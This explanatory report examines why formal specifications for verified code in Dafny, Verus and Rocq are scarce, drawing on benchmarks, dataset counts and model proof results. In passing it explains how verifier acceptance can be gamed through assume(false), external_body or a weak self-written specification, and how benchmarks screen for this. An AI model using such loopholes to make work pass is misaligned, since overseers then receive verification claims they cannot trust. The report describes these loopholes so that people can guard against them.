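# The scarcity of formal specifications for verified code generation in Dafny, Verus and Coq

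## What a formal specification is and what a verifier proves

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking every step, that a program meets its *formal specification*. The specification defines which inputs the program must handle and which outputs are correct for them. Someone must write it in logic rather than English so that it is exact enough to reason about. The proof covers all inputs, while testing checks only the inputs chosen for it.

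Few programs come with a formal specification. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, calls this a significant obstacle to verifying production code. The problem matters more now that language models write much of the world's code. In what researchers call *verified code generation*, a model produces both code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets a formal specification, but the proof is of little use if the specification is poor.

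The program that checks the proof is called a *verifier*. This report discusses three. Dafny, created by K. Rustan M. Leino at Microsoft Research, is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Verus adds verification to Rust, a widely used language for systems software. Rocq is a proof assistant, a tool for building mathematical proofs that a machine can check. Version 9.0, released in March 2025, completed its renaming from Coq (Rocq, 2025).

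### One program, its specification and its hints

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of finding the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted array, or returning -1 if k is absent. Positions start at zero, and the array is in ascending order, with repeats allowed. Here is the task in Dafny, with each line marked.

```dafny
predicate Sorted(a: array<int>)                              // specification
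  reads a                                                    // specification
{
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]      // specification
}

method Leftmost(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires Sorted(a)                                         // specification
  ensures pos == -1 ==>
    forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != k              // specification
  ensures pos != -1 ==>
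    0 <= pos < a.Length && a[pos] == k                       // specification
  ensures pos != -1 ==>
    forall i :: 0 <= i < pos ==> a[i] != k                   // specification
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;                                 // code
  while lo < hi                                              // code
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length                      // hint
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < k           // hint
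    invariant forall i :: hi <= i < a.Length ==> k <= a[i]   // hint
    decreases hi - lo                                        // hint
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;                                // code
    if a[mid] < k { lo := mid + 1; } else { hi := mid; }     // code
  }
  if lo < a.Length && a[lo] == k { return lo; }              // code
  return -1;                                                 // code
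}
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies", and `forall i ::` means "for every i". The `requires` clause is the *precondition*, which limits the allowed inputs. The three `ensures` clauses form the *postcondition*, which states what must be true of the output. The definition of `Sorted` is also part of the specification because the precondition uses it, so an error in it would change what the verifier proves.

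Some examples from Agarwal and colleagues show how the clauses work. For the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, the right answer is 1. Position 3 also holds a 20, but the last `ensures` clause rules it out because there is an earlier 20 at position 1. For k = 24, only -1 satisfies the specification. The array [3, 2, 3] fails the precondition, so the specification doesn't require any particular answer for it. A *negative test* pairs an input with a wrong output, such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20 with the answer 3, and a good specification must reject it.

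The postcondition leaves exactly one answer for every sorted array. If k is absent, no position can satisfy the second `ensures` clause, so the answer has to be -1. If k is present, the first clause excludes -1 and the other two leave only the leftmost match. (The binary searches in the tutorials of Dafny and Verus promise less: any match will do.)

The `invariant` and `decreases` clauses are *hints*, annotations such as assertions and loop invariants that help the verifier find a proof. A loop may run any number of times, so Dafny needs an invariant, a fact that holds before the loop and after every pass. The invariants here divide the array into a left part where every element is below k, a right part where every element is at least k, and an unexplored middle. Both outer parts start empty, and each pass enlarges one of them. When the middle is empty, `lo` is the only index where the first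 k can be. This reasoning is the *proof*, which Dafny's solver works out from the hints without anyone writing it down in full.

Deleting a hint can make a proof fail but cannot change the meaning of a successful one. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a function's contract and the "scaffolding" around it. The guide to Verus, however, counts assertions and loop invariants as specifications, so a project's "lines of specification" may include a good deal of scaffolding.

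### What acceptance establishes

Write P for the precondition, C for the code and Q for the postcondition. The claim a verifier checks is then the *Hoare triple*, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

Wang and colleagues define the triple as holding if, for every input that satisfies P and on which C terminates, the output satisfies Q. *Verifier acceptance*, meaning that the tool reports no error, establishes that the triple holds, but not that P and Q describe the intended behavior.

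The condition about terminating matters because a program that loops forever on every input never returns a wrong output, and so satisfies every triple. Kansas State University's *Termination*, a textbook chapter, uses "total correctness" for the stronger guarantee that the program also stops. Dafny proves termination except in loops that the programmer has exempted. It looks for a quantity that shrinks on each pass and cannot shrink forever. The clause `decreases hi - lo` above supplies one, though Dafny would infer it if the clause were omitted. Verus by default requires a `decreases` clause on loops and recursive functions, but its check of a function assumes that every function it calls terminates. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* therefore recommends treating the result as a lint, or warning tool, and programmers can turn the check off. Rocq accepts the definition of a recursive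 function only if it can confirm that the recursion ends.

Acceptance also depends on how much the programmer exempted from checking. In Verus, `assume` adds a fact without proof, so after `assume(false)` the tool will accept that 2 + 2 equals 5. `external_body` makes Verus rely on a function's postcondition without checking its body. Projects have legitimate uses for this, such as at the boundary with unverified input and output code, but anyone judging a claim that code was "verified" should search the files for both `assume` and `external_body`.

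Specifications also determine what one part of a program can rely on in another. Dafny checks each method separately and, when it checks a caller, uses only the called method's specification. Its tutorial has an absolute-value method whose specification guarantees only that the result is at least zero. The code is correct, but Dafny cannot prove that the method returns 3 when given 3, because a method that always returned 0 would satisfy the same specification. A missing clause can therefore block proofs elsewhere in the program, and people sometimes discover the omission this way.

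### The same specification in Verus and Rocq

The Verus version carries over almost clause by clause:

```rust
fn leftmost(a: &Vec<i64>, k: i64) -> (pos: i64)
    requires
        a.len() <= i64::MAX,
        forall|i: int, j: int| 0 <= i <= j < a.len() ==> a[i] <= a[j],
    ensures
        pos == -1 ==> forall|i: int| 0 <= i < a.len() ==> a[i] != k,
        pos != -1 ==> 0 <= pos < a.len() && a[pos as int] == k,
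        pos != -1 ==> forall|i: int| 0 <= i < pos ==> a[i] != k,
```

The one new line bounds the array's length because the Rust function returns a 64-bit number, which has to be large enough to hold every position. Dafny's `int` is a mathematical integer and has no size limit. The body and its invariants would follow as in Dafny. Verus erases specifications and hints before compilation, so they don't slow the program down.

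In Rocq the specification is a freestanding logical proposition, and correctness is a theorem about a function, here `leftmost`, whose code stands elsewhere:

```coq
From Stdlib Require Import ZArith List.
Open Scope Z_scope.

Definition sorted (a : list Z) : Prop :=
  forall i j : nat, (i < j < length a)%nat -> nth i a 0 <= nth j a 0.

Definition leftmost_post (a : list Z) (k pos : Z) : Prop :=
  (pos = -1 /\ ~ In k a) \/
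  (exists p : nat, pos = Z.of_nat p /\ (p < length a)%nat /\
     nth p a 0 = k /\ forall i : nat, (i < p)%nat -> nth i a 0 <> k).

Theorem leftmost_correct : forall (a : list Z) (k : Z),
  sorted a -> leftmost_post a k (leftmost a k).
```

The symbols `/\`, `\/` and `~` mean "and", "or" and "not". The precondition is the part of the theorem before the last arrow. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this style for specifications that mention only input and output and so fit any implementation in any language.

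The larger difference is whether a person or a program finds the proof. Dafny translates the annotated program into an intermediate language, Boogie, and passes the resulting proof obligations to Z3, according to the course notes of LEAP at Chapman. Z3 is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that automatically searches for proofs about integers, arrays and similar objects. Verus also uses Z3. If the search succeeds, nobody needs to write proof steps. A failed search may mean that the code doesn't match the specification, or only that the solver missed a proof that exists.

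A program that a verifier rejects may well be correct, because the wording of a specification alone can decide whether the proof succeeds. In Verus' binary search example, the sortedness condition compares any two positions, and the proof goes through automatically. Comparing only neighbours, `v[i] <= v[i + 1]`, describes the same arrays, but the solver can then keep making deductions indefinitely and stops only when it hits its resource limit.

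In Rocq, a person or a model builds the proof with *tactics*, commands that each transform the statement still to prove. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) gives a small example, a proof that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. One tactic splits the theorem into the case of zero and the step from n to n + 1. Another simplifies, a third rewrites using the assumption that the theorem holds for n, and the last confirms that both sides are now identical. The closing command, `Qed`, has Rocq's kernel, a small component, check the finished proof. According to Rocq's reference manual, users need to trust only the kernel, because it would reject an invalid proof produced by a faulty tactic. Users of Dafny or Verus have to trust more software, namely the translation into logic and the solver.

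Rocq also has automation, such as `lia`, which Rocq's *Introduction and Contents* mentions and which solves problems in linear integer arithmetic automatically. Still, proofs take a lot of manual work. Bayazıt and colleagues cite an earlier Rocq verification of a Haskell library that took 8.9 lines of proof per line of code. Programmers either write the program in Rocq and extract it to a language such as OCaml, or first represent an existing program in Rocq, which adds a translation that must be correct.

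### Faithful, weak, over-strong and trivial specifications

A *faithful* specification accepts exactly the behaviour the user intended. Agarwal and colleagues treat the user's intention and the formal specification as two sets of input–output pairs, so the specification is faithful if the sets are equal. Lahiri points out that no algorithm can confirm this in general, because the intention exists only in informal language.

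A *weak* specification accepts some wrong outputs, so a verifier may certify a wrong program. An *over-strong* one rejects some correct behaviour, so a correct program may fail to verify. One specification can have both faults, on different inputs. The weakest specifications are *trivial*: any program meets them, because the postcondition is always true or the precondition is never true.

Adding a requirement to the precondition weakens the specification, because the program may then do anything on the inputs the precondition excludes. If `Leftmost` required an array without repeats, code that fails on repeated values would still pass. Dropping `Sorted(a)` would make the specification too strong for any binary search to meet.

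Many papers describe these faults with "sound" and "complete", but in opposite senses, a problem that "weak" and "over-strong" avoid. Lahiri calls a postcondition sound if it accepts all the correct input–output pairs in a test set, and complete to the degree that it rejects altered outputs. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts nothing incorrect and complete if it accepts everything correct. A postcondition that is always true is therefore sound in Lahiri's usage and unsound in theirs. Wang and colleagues agree with Agarwal and colleagues about postconditions, but they call a precondition that excludes valid inputs unsound, while Agarwal and colleagues call it incomplete.

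### Three tasks, and where scarcity bites

Results on "AI and verified code" can refer to quite different tasks, depending on what the model receives.

In *proof writing*, the model gets both the code and the specification and supplies only hints or proof steps. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) creates such exercises by deleting every proof annotation from programs that already verify. Models got good at this early. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that success on pure Dafny verification rose from 68% to 96% within a year. Each exercise needs a program that somebody has already specified, so the scarcity of specifications limits the supply of exercises for training and testing, but it doesn't affect a user who already has such a program.

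In *code generation from a specification*, the model receives the specification and writes the code and the proof. Bursuc and colleagues, who call this "vericoding", measured success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant comparable to Rocq. Adding a plain-language description made no significant difference. Those rates are from September 2025 and models have improved a lot since, but even a better model needs a specification for each new program, so a team that has only a paragraph of requirements cannot use this method until it has one.

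In *specification writing*, the model writes the specification as well as the code. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), the model receives only an informal requirement and a function signature, writes a specification, and then writes code to satisfy it. Turning an informal requirement into a formal specification is called *specification autoformalization*. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats it as part of a wider problem, with solutions ranging from a few clarifying tests to full functional specifications.

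Models have been much worse at writing formal specifications than at writing code. On *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 97.51% of the problems when asked for code and 57.16% when asked for a specification. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 95.43% and 27.24%. *VeriContest* attributes the gap to models knowing formal specifications far less well than ordinary code. That seems plausible because there are few specifications to learn from, but the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from lack of practice and how much from the difficulty of the task.

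In this third task, the model writes both the specification and the code, so nobody has to supply a specification in advance. But the verifier then compares one model output with another, and code passes more easily if the specification is weak. Something independent has to represent the user's intention. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark in Lean, lets the model write its own specification but still requires a proof that the code meets a *reference specification* supplied by the benchmark. Outside a benchmark there is usually no reference specification, so tests or a person reading the model's specification must provide the check.

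## How many specifications exist, in mathematics and in software

Nobody keeps a census of formal specifications, so the best counts come from the datasets that researchers assemble to train and test models. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach et al., 2024) compares such datasets. It lists three collections of machine-checked proofs under mathematics, with about 71,000, 99,000 and 138,000 entries, and collections of ordinary programs with up to 10,000 entries. It lists only two collections of programs that come with both a specification and a proof, Clover with 66 programs and dafny-synthesis with 153, for a total of 219 programs.

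Bursuc and colleagues drew up a similar list in September 2025. The main entries from both lists are below. Isabelle, like Lean and Rocq, is a proof assistant.

| Dataset | Language | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | Isabelle | theorems | 183,000 |
| LeanDojo | Lean | theorems | 98,734 |
| CoqGym | Rocq | theorems | 71,000 |
| APPS | Python | programs without proofs | 10,000 |
| DafnyBench | Dafny | verified programs | 782 |
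| VerifyThisBench | Dafny, Why3 and others | verification problems | 481 |
| Verified Cogen | Verus and others | verification problems | 223 |
| VERINA | Lean | programming problems with specifications | 189 |
| CLEVER | Lean | programming problems with specifications | 161 |
| Verus-Bench | Verus | verification problems | 150 |

Formalized mathematics has grown a lot since then. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, held 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions by mid-2026, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*. In September 2026, an Anthropic model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the result is 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib, and that the model proved about 30,300 theorems along the way.

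The number of human-written verified programs has hardly grown. In July 2026, *Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger et al., 2026) still described DafnyBench as the largest public dataset of Dafny programs. Bursuc and colleagues have a bigger collection of 12,504 specifications, but models translated or generated most of them. Poesia and colleagues also released over 100,000 synthetic verified programs. A model decided what each program should do, so they are useful as training material but don't record what anyone wanted from a piece of software.

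The ratio between the two sides is rough because a theorem and a program are different units. Mathlib has about 280 theorems for each program in DafnyBench, but those programs average 2.12 methods each, or about 1,700 in all, so the ratio of theorems to methods is about 130 to 1. Theorem counts are also inflated by intermediate steps. These make up nearly all of the 30,300 theorems in the Fermat proof, and a reader who wants to know what the proof establishes needs to check only one statement and the definitions it uses. Verified software also has such steps, since a lemma has its own precondition and postcondition but serves as a hint. Even with generous allowances for these differences, the gap is around two orders of magnitude.

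### Dafny: from 15,000 files to 782 programs

To build DafnyBench, Loughridge and colleagues searched GitHub for every public Dafny file up to the end of 2023 and found about 15,000. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left about 5,000. They then dropped the files that failed verification and the files from Clover, which they planned to add separately, leaving 1,112.

Of the 1,112 files, 374 had no postcondition (`ensures` clause), and 459 had no hints (assertions or loop invariants). The researchers removed every file with either gap and kept 556. But 738 files had at least one postcondition, and the researchers removed 182 of those only because the benchmark needed hints to delete. So 556 undercounts the specified Dafny files on GitHub at the time.

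The other third of the files, 374 in all, passed the verifier without any postconditions, so calling them "verified" can mislead. Dafny still checks such files for out-of-range array accesses, loops that never end and failed assertions, which is useful, but it has no statement of the right output to check against. Files with an `ensures` clause may also be weakly specified. The filter looked only for the keyword, and Loughridge and colleagues note that some specifications in Clover simply repeat the implementation.

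Adding 62 programs from Clover and 164 from dafny-synthesis brought the total to 782 programs, with about 53,000 lines of code. (The 219 in the paper's comparison comes from slightly different counts for the same two sources.) Each program fits in a single file, so there are no multi-file projects. Some of the programs from GitHub lack a proper plain-language description, which limits their use for specification autoformalization, where training requires pairs of descriptions and specifications. When Bursuc and colleagues turned DafnyBench into exercises in writing code from a specification, only 443 of 929 exercises passed their checks on compilation, formatting and quality.

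For the benchmark's own task, restoring hints, Loughridge and colleagues deleted every assertion and loop invariant from a program without marking where they had been, then asked a model to put back whatever Dafny needed. An attempt succeeded if the program verified, the `requires` and `ensures` clauses were unchanged, and the model hadn't switched off checking or assumed something false. Each model had up to ten attempts and saw Dafny's error message after each failure.

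Claude 3 Opus did best in 2024, with 67.8%, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 44.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best models solved about 54% on the first attempt and gained little after the fifth, so the error messages helped less than one might hope. Success also fell as programs got longer and needed more hints.

A year later, Bursuc and colleagues reran the task with the original prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89.2% of the 782 programs. The 96% mentioned earlier is the share of programs that at least one of their models solved, so 89.2% is the more relevant figure for someone choosing a single model.

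Dafny verifies 26.9% of the programs with no hints, so a model that does nothing useful already scores more than a quarter. On the remaining programs, the best single-model score rose from about 56% to about 85%. Later models may also have seen some of the answers in training, because the files had been on public GitHub since 2023 or earlier, often with the original hints in them. Loughridge and colleagues raised that risk, but improvements on newer code, described below, make it unlikely that memorization explains most of the gain.

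None of this measures whether a model can write a specification. Loughridge and colleagues list this as a limitation and say the "pivotal question" is which properties an algorithm must satisfy.

### Verus: a handful of systems

Verus is a much newer tool. When Chen, Lu and colleagues looked for training data for *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024), they found fewer than 500 Rust files on GitHub that Verus had verified. Counting whole systems is more useful, because they contain the kind of specification that a real project needs.

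*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) gathers eight open-source systems verified with Verus: the operating system Atmosphere, a page table for another operating system, a memory allocator, a replication library, a key-value store, a storage system for persistent memory, a library for parsing binary data, and Anvil, which verifies controllers for the cluster-management software Kubernetes. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes these eight as almost all such systems. They come to under 200,000 lines and yielded 849 verification tasks. The same paper predicts that the total will stay below a million lines for the next couple of years, which is too little to train a large model on.

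By November 2026 the count was somewhat higher. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) uses six projects totalling 230,300 lines. Five were among the earlier eight, and the sixth, TLA-RS, has 94,600 lines. Adding it to the earlier total would give something under 300,000 lines, assuming the other projects haven't grown much. Silva and colleagues left out the memory allocator and the replication library because neither verifies with any release of Verus that they could build. Verified code needs maintenance as its verifier changes, so a list of everything ever verified overstates how much is usable today.

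The number of tasks also overstates the number of specifications. VeruSAGE-Bench has 849 tasks, but they come from eight systems, and for someone who wants examples of how to specify a system, the relevant sample size is closer to eight. A task contains 498 lines of specification on average, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus benchmarks of small programs. If the tasks shared no lines, their specifications would total over 420,000 lines, more than twice the size of all eight systems, so they must share most of their definitions. In the Anvil controller tasks, which average 2,037 lines of specification, much of that text describes one state machine for the whole system.

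### Rocq: many theorems, not many programs

The Rocq collections look far bigger, but they mix mathematics with software. *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) introduced CoqGym, which has 70,856 human-written proofs from 123 projects. The projects are Coq's standard library and the packages in its public index that compiled. *Passport* (2022) describes them as mathematical formalizations, programs proven correct, and libraries for automating proofs. The programs include the C compiler CompCert and the distributed-systems project Verdi, and the mathematics includes set theory. Loughridge and colleagues therefore counted some verified software as mathematics when they put all of CoqGym's 71,000 proofs in that category. Software had more than 219 verified examples in 2024, but no one has a good figure for the total.

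To build CoqStoq, the larger successor, Thompson, Fisher and colleagues (*Rango*, 2024) collected every open-source GitHub repository whose main language was Coq on 5 November 2023, regardless of popularity, and kept the files that compiled under Coq 8.18. This gave 196,929 theorems from 2,226 repositories. They set aside 12 well-maintained projects, with 10,396 theorems, as a test set.

That test set mixes mathematics and software. CompCert alone contributes 6,091 theorems, or 59%, so by theorem count the test set is mostly about one piece of software. The four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map, contributes 1,341, and there are smaller projects on set theory, Zorn's lemma and Huffman coding, a compression method. CompCert's users care about the specification that the compiled program behaves as the C source prescribes. Most of the 6,091 theorems are steps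 towards proving that, such as a lemma that two ways of relocating values in memory can be chained. Someone would have to read the remaining 2,214 repositories to sort them into mathematics and software, because GitHub gives both the same language label.

It is also easy to produce more theorems without specifying any more programs. A proof in Rocq passes through intermediate goals, and each goal can serve as a small theorem with its own short proof. Yang and Deng extracted over 400,000 additional proofs from CoqGym this way, which are useful for training models to prove theorems.

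### Why theorems come with statements and programs don't

A mathematician has to state a theorem to publish it, because the statement is the result and the proof supports it. But a program can run, sell and satisfy its users without anyone writing down precisely what it should do.

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues that most systems have too many partial specifications. The intended behavior is spread across design documents, slides, user stories, tests, comments, regulations and the team's habits. For an old system, the code's current behavior may count as the specification. When asked for a specification of a giant system, clients have produced a two-slide presentation or 7,000 pages of semi-structured prose.

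These sources disagree, and the disagreements are often not bugs. When Galois' engineer finds that a system does one thing and its documents imply another, a typical answer is that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed it six months ago. Writing a specification with the client is difficult for a different reason. A formal specification has to settle what happens in every situation it covers, and the client often hasn't thought about a given situation and has no view on it.

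Galois' main example is the PDF format, which is hard to specify despite having a maintained standard, many implementations and a huge supply of files. Users blame their PDF reader when a file won't open, so each reader repairs malformed files, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection of PDFs, most are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification in a project funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Galois acknowledges in the essay that the specification matches neither what real PDF readers do nor an agreed view of what they should do.

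The essay's title is too strong as a claim about all software. Finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array has a good specification, and so do many library functions. The essay allows that most systems have a core that obeys some formal specification. It also points to narrow properties that are easy to state, such as the absence of memory errors, which Rust's compiler enforces for a large class of programs. The argument is much more convincing for complete specifications of large applications, such as a web browser or a word processor.

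Galois also says that a system is easy to specify when its description uses simple mathematics and is easy to reason about, the system has a clear boundary, its designers and users agree on what it should do, and the description stays valid when the code changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (minimal operating-system cores) fit these criteria well. The verified software counted above is very similar, and includes a compiler, a page table, an allocator and a parsing library. The existing specifications are therefore few and skewed toward systems that are easy to specify. A model or a person who learns from them will see very little that resembles a billing system or a mobile app.

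Stating mathematics formally can also be hard. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a recent result by the mathematician Peter Scholze. Translating just the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean took a team of experts a month. But they had a precise text to translate and an author who knew what it meant. Such work also produces definitions that others can reuse. The dashboard *Technical Report* describes a February 2026 snapshot of Mathlib in which 308,129 declarations had 8.4 million dependency links, about 27 each. A new theorem about rings can use the library's definition of a ring, but a new billing system has no comparable library of agreed definitions for invoices, refunds and late fees, and its rules will probably change.

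### Three shortages, with different remedies

People often describe all this as a lack of data, which runs together several problems. Chen and colleagues separate three for Verus.

Programs that Verus can verify are scarce because it supports only part of Rust. In 2024, it had partial or no support for several common features, such as iterators and hash maps, and large projects usually need restructuring before Verus can handle them. Small programs are easier to convert but may have nothing worth proving, as in the standard example of a program that prints a greeting. Dafny programs are also scarce, because few people write ordinary software in Dafny.

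Specifications are scarce because ordinary Rust code doesn't have them. Chen and colleagues could collect them only from the few hundred files that Verus had already verified.

Proofs are scarce because they take so much expert time. A couple of thousand lines of Verus proof took experts many months. Tan puts the usual ratio of proof to code in published projects at between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1. Models were little help at first. In 2024, a month of continuous calls to GPT-4o produced correct proofs for fewer than 20% of a set of small functions with model-written specifications.

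Better models help with the three shortages to very different degrees, mainly because the available checks differ. If a model translates a program into the supported part of Rust, the compiler can reject code outside that part, and tests can compare the translation with the original. A verifier can check a proof without human help, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep any that pass. Specifications have no equivalent check, because a verifier can accept one that doesn't match what the user intended. More computation can therefore produce programs and proofs almost directly, but it can produce faithful specifications only if there is some other evidence of the user's intention.

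### Does scarcity still hold models back?

The strongest models are very good at writing Verus, even though few examples of it exist. This is a good objection to the idea that scarce data is the obstacle.

Yang and colleagues gave models the 849 tasks from the eight Verus systems, with the specification supplied and all proof annotations removed. Using a general-purpose coding agent, o4-mini proved 17% of the tasks, GPT-5 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 94%. Memorized answers can't explain these results, because Opus 4.5 also proved 93% of the 157 tasks from the Atmosphere operating system, which was not public until after the models' training data ended. In one operating-system project, models completed 33 proofs that the experts hadn't yet finished.

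*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* offers a possible reason, which is that strong models know Rust well, Verus shares its syntax, and general knowledge about why programs are correct carries over. The trend is similar in Rocq. Thompson and colleagues' specialized tool proved 32% of the CoqStoq test theorems in 2024. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported 90.3% on a sample from CoqStoq, and general coding agents did about as well at higher cost. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The *RAIN* agent also scored above 90% on a repository published after the model's release.

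A shortage of Verus or Rocq examples no longer prevents the best models from writing good proofs, but it still matters for smaller and cheaper models, which don't transfer their knowledge nearly as well. Researchers therefore keep generating synthetic proofs for them. Opus 4.5 cost $13.65 per task on average. Proofs of large systems also remain difficult when nobody has broken them into steps. For 460 of the tasks, the human experts had used helper lemmas, whose statements the benchmark normally leaves in place. Without those statements, Opus 4.5 fell from 92% to 87% on these tasks overall, but it solved only 41% on the Anvil controller, at $96 a task.

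Silva and colleagues studied that difficulty more closely with newer models, including GPT-6 Sol. They turned each of 819 verification targets into a series of levels, starting with one missing lemma and ending with every lemma gone. On a sample of 60 targets, with a budget of $5 per attempt, the strongest agent solved the final level for 52. It could reliably solve only 35% of the levels, but this understates the agent's performance because one Anvil target accounts for 894 of the sample's 2,784 levels. Successful proofs by GPT-6 Sol rarely recreated the missing lemmas and instead split the problem in other ways, which is further evidence against memorization.

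The objection therefore refutes the claim that models can't learn to prove things from so little verified code. It doesn't show that specifications are any less scarce, because all these experiments begin with a specification that somebody else wrote. In VeruSAGE-Bench, the systems' original developers wrote the specifications, which run to hundreds of lines per task. Silva and colleagues' checker rejects any answer that weakens the specification. Their method produces 10,095 levels from six projects, which are useful as harder exercises now that older benchmarks are nearly solved, but they all reuse the specifications that those projects already had.

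General knowledge may partly make up for scarce examples in specification writing as well. A model with general knowledge of sorting doesn't need thousands of Verus specifications to state that an output is sorted. But the *VeriContest* scores given earlier were far lower for specifications than for code, which suggests that general knowledge transferred much less completely to writing specifications in that benchmark. Scores on proofs rose very quickly once models improved, and scores on specifications may do the same. However, a benchmark problem comes with a clear description and a settled answer. In an ordinary project, some of the information is missing because nobody has decided yet what the software should do, and more training doesn't supply it.

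Galois predicts that if proofs became easy to produce, every compiler and microkernel would quickly be verified, and progress would then stall for lack of specifications. Metz, reporting for The New York Times in November 2026 on startups that want to verify the world's software in Lean, notes that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people start using it. A team with a good specification for a microkernel can already have a model write much of the proof, but a team building a web application from user stories will find almost no specifications to copy in the collections counted here.

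## Adding specifications by translating programming problems

The most common way to get more specifications is to start from programming exercises. An exercise already has a plain-language description, a reference solution and some tests, so it needs only a formal specification. Researchers mostly use three collections of Python exercises. MBPP has about 1,000 tasks for beginners, HumanEval has 164 short functions, and APPS has 10,000 harder problems in the style of coding interviews and contests.

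### From an exercise to a specification

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, built the dataset usually called dafny-synthesis by translating MBPP programming problems. They had first searched GitHub for Dafny code, but none of the 188 repositories they found had plain-language descriptions of what the code should do. So they took 427 MBPP tasks with manually inspected solutions, dropped 82 that relied on Python-specific data types or libraries, and sampled 228 of the rest.

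The researchers translated 50 of these exercises by hand. For each, they rewrote the Python solution in Dafny, wrote the precondition and postcondition, and added hints and corrections until Dafny accepted the result. The work took two of them about 220 hours, or more than four hours per exercise, although a beginner could solve the same exercises in Python and the solutions were already available.

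GPT-4 attempted the other 178, writing the specification, the code and the hints together. Passing verification was a poor test of specification quality. When GPT-4 saw only the description, Dafny accepted its methods for 104 exercises, but 48 of those methods had no postcondition and 15 had a weak one. For example, the postcondition for a method that should interleave three sequences required only that the output be three times as long as each input. With five similar worked examples in the prompt, the number of accepted methods rose to 114, all with postconditions. Two of the researchers judged 103 of these postconditions strong, 3 weak and 8 wrong. The 103 methods with strong postconditions and the 50 written by hand make up the dataset of 153.

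Models have improved a lot since then, but the standard procedure is still to choose exercises, translate them, run the verifier, and have someone check the translations that pass.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) automated part of that last step. It uses six checks to compare a program's plain-language description, specification and code. One is ordinary verification of the code against the specification. In each of the other five, a model writes one of the three items from only one of the others, and the new version has to match the original. For example, the model writes a specification from the description, and Dafny tries to prove that it is equivalent to the existing one. In another check, the model writes code from the specification. If the specification is too weak to determine the output, the new code will probably behave differently from the original on the test inputs.

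Sun and colleagues tried this on 60 small textbook programs they had written in Dafny, each with four deliberately inconsistent variants. (DafnyBench's slightly higher counts for Clover probably come from a later version.) With ten tries per check, the method accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 variants. In a more realistic test, GPT-4 wrote both the code and the specification from the description, 20 times per program. The checks accepted at least one correct answer for 39 of the 60 programs and no incorrect answers for any of them.

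The researchers also ran the checks on the 50 exercises that Misu and colleagues had done by hand. Of these, 33 were simple enough for the method, and it rejected 9. Six of the 9 were faulty. Five had a description that contradicted the precondition, and one had a postcondition far too weak for its description. At least 18% of the 33 programs tested therefore had a fault that verification had not caught and the people who wrote them had missed.

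The method needs a description precise enough to fix a single output for every input, and the 2023 version handled only single methods without helper definitions. GPT-4 was lenient when comparing two descriptions and often overlooked missing information. Much of the protection against errors came from the check in which Dafny compares two specifications. If the description is wrong about what the user wanted, a specification and code that agree with it will pass all six checks.

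### Other collections

Two Lean benchmarks require the model to write a specification as well as code and a proof. *CLEVER* (2025) has human-written specifications for 161 of HumanEval's 164 exercises. *VERINA* has 189 tasks on algorithms and data structures. VerusBench, which has 150 Verus tasks, provides the specification and code, so the model writes only the proof.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *AlgoVeri* from textbook algorithms instead of short exercises. Its 77 problems include red-black trees, maximum flow and Gaussian elimination. Formal-methods experts wrote each specification in Dafny, Verus and Lean, with the same meaning in all three. The team relied on experts partly because tests had not reliably caught errors in specifications. Harmonic, an AI company that works on formal proof, had reported errors in 10% of VERINA's specifications even though they had been tested.

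Specifications written by experts can also be faulty. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit all 161 CLEVER tasks and judged 80 of the human-written reference specifications faulty. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

| Dataset | Language | Specifications | Who wrote them | Checks on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
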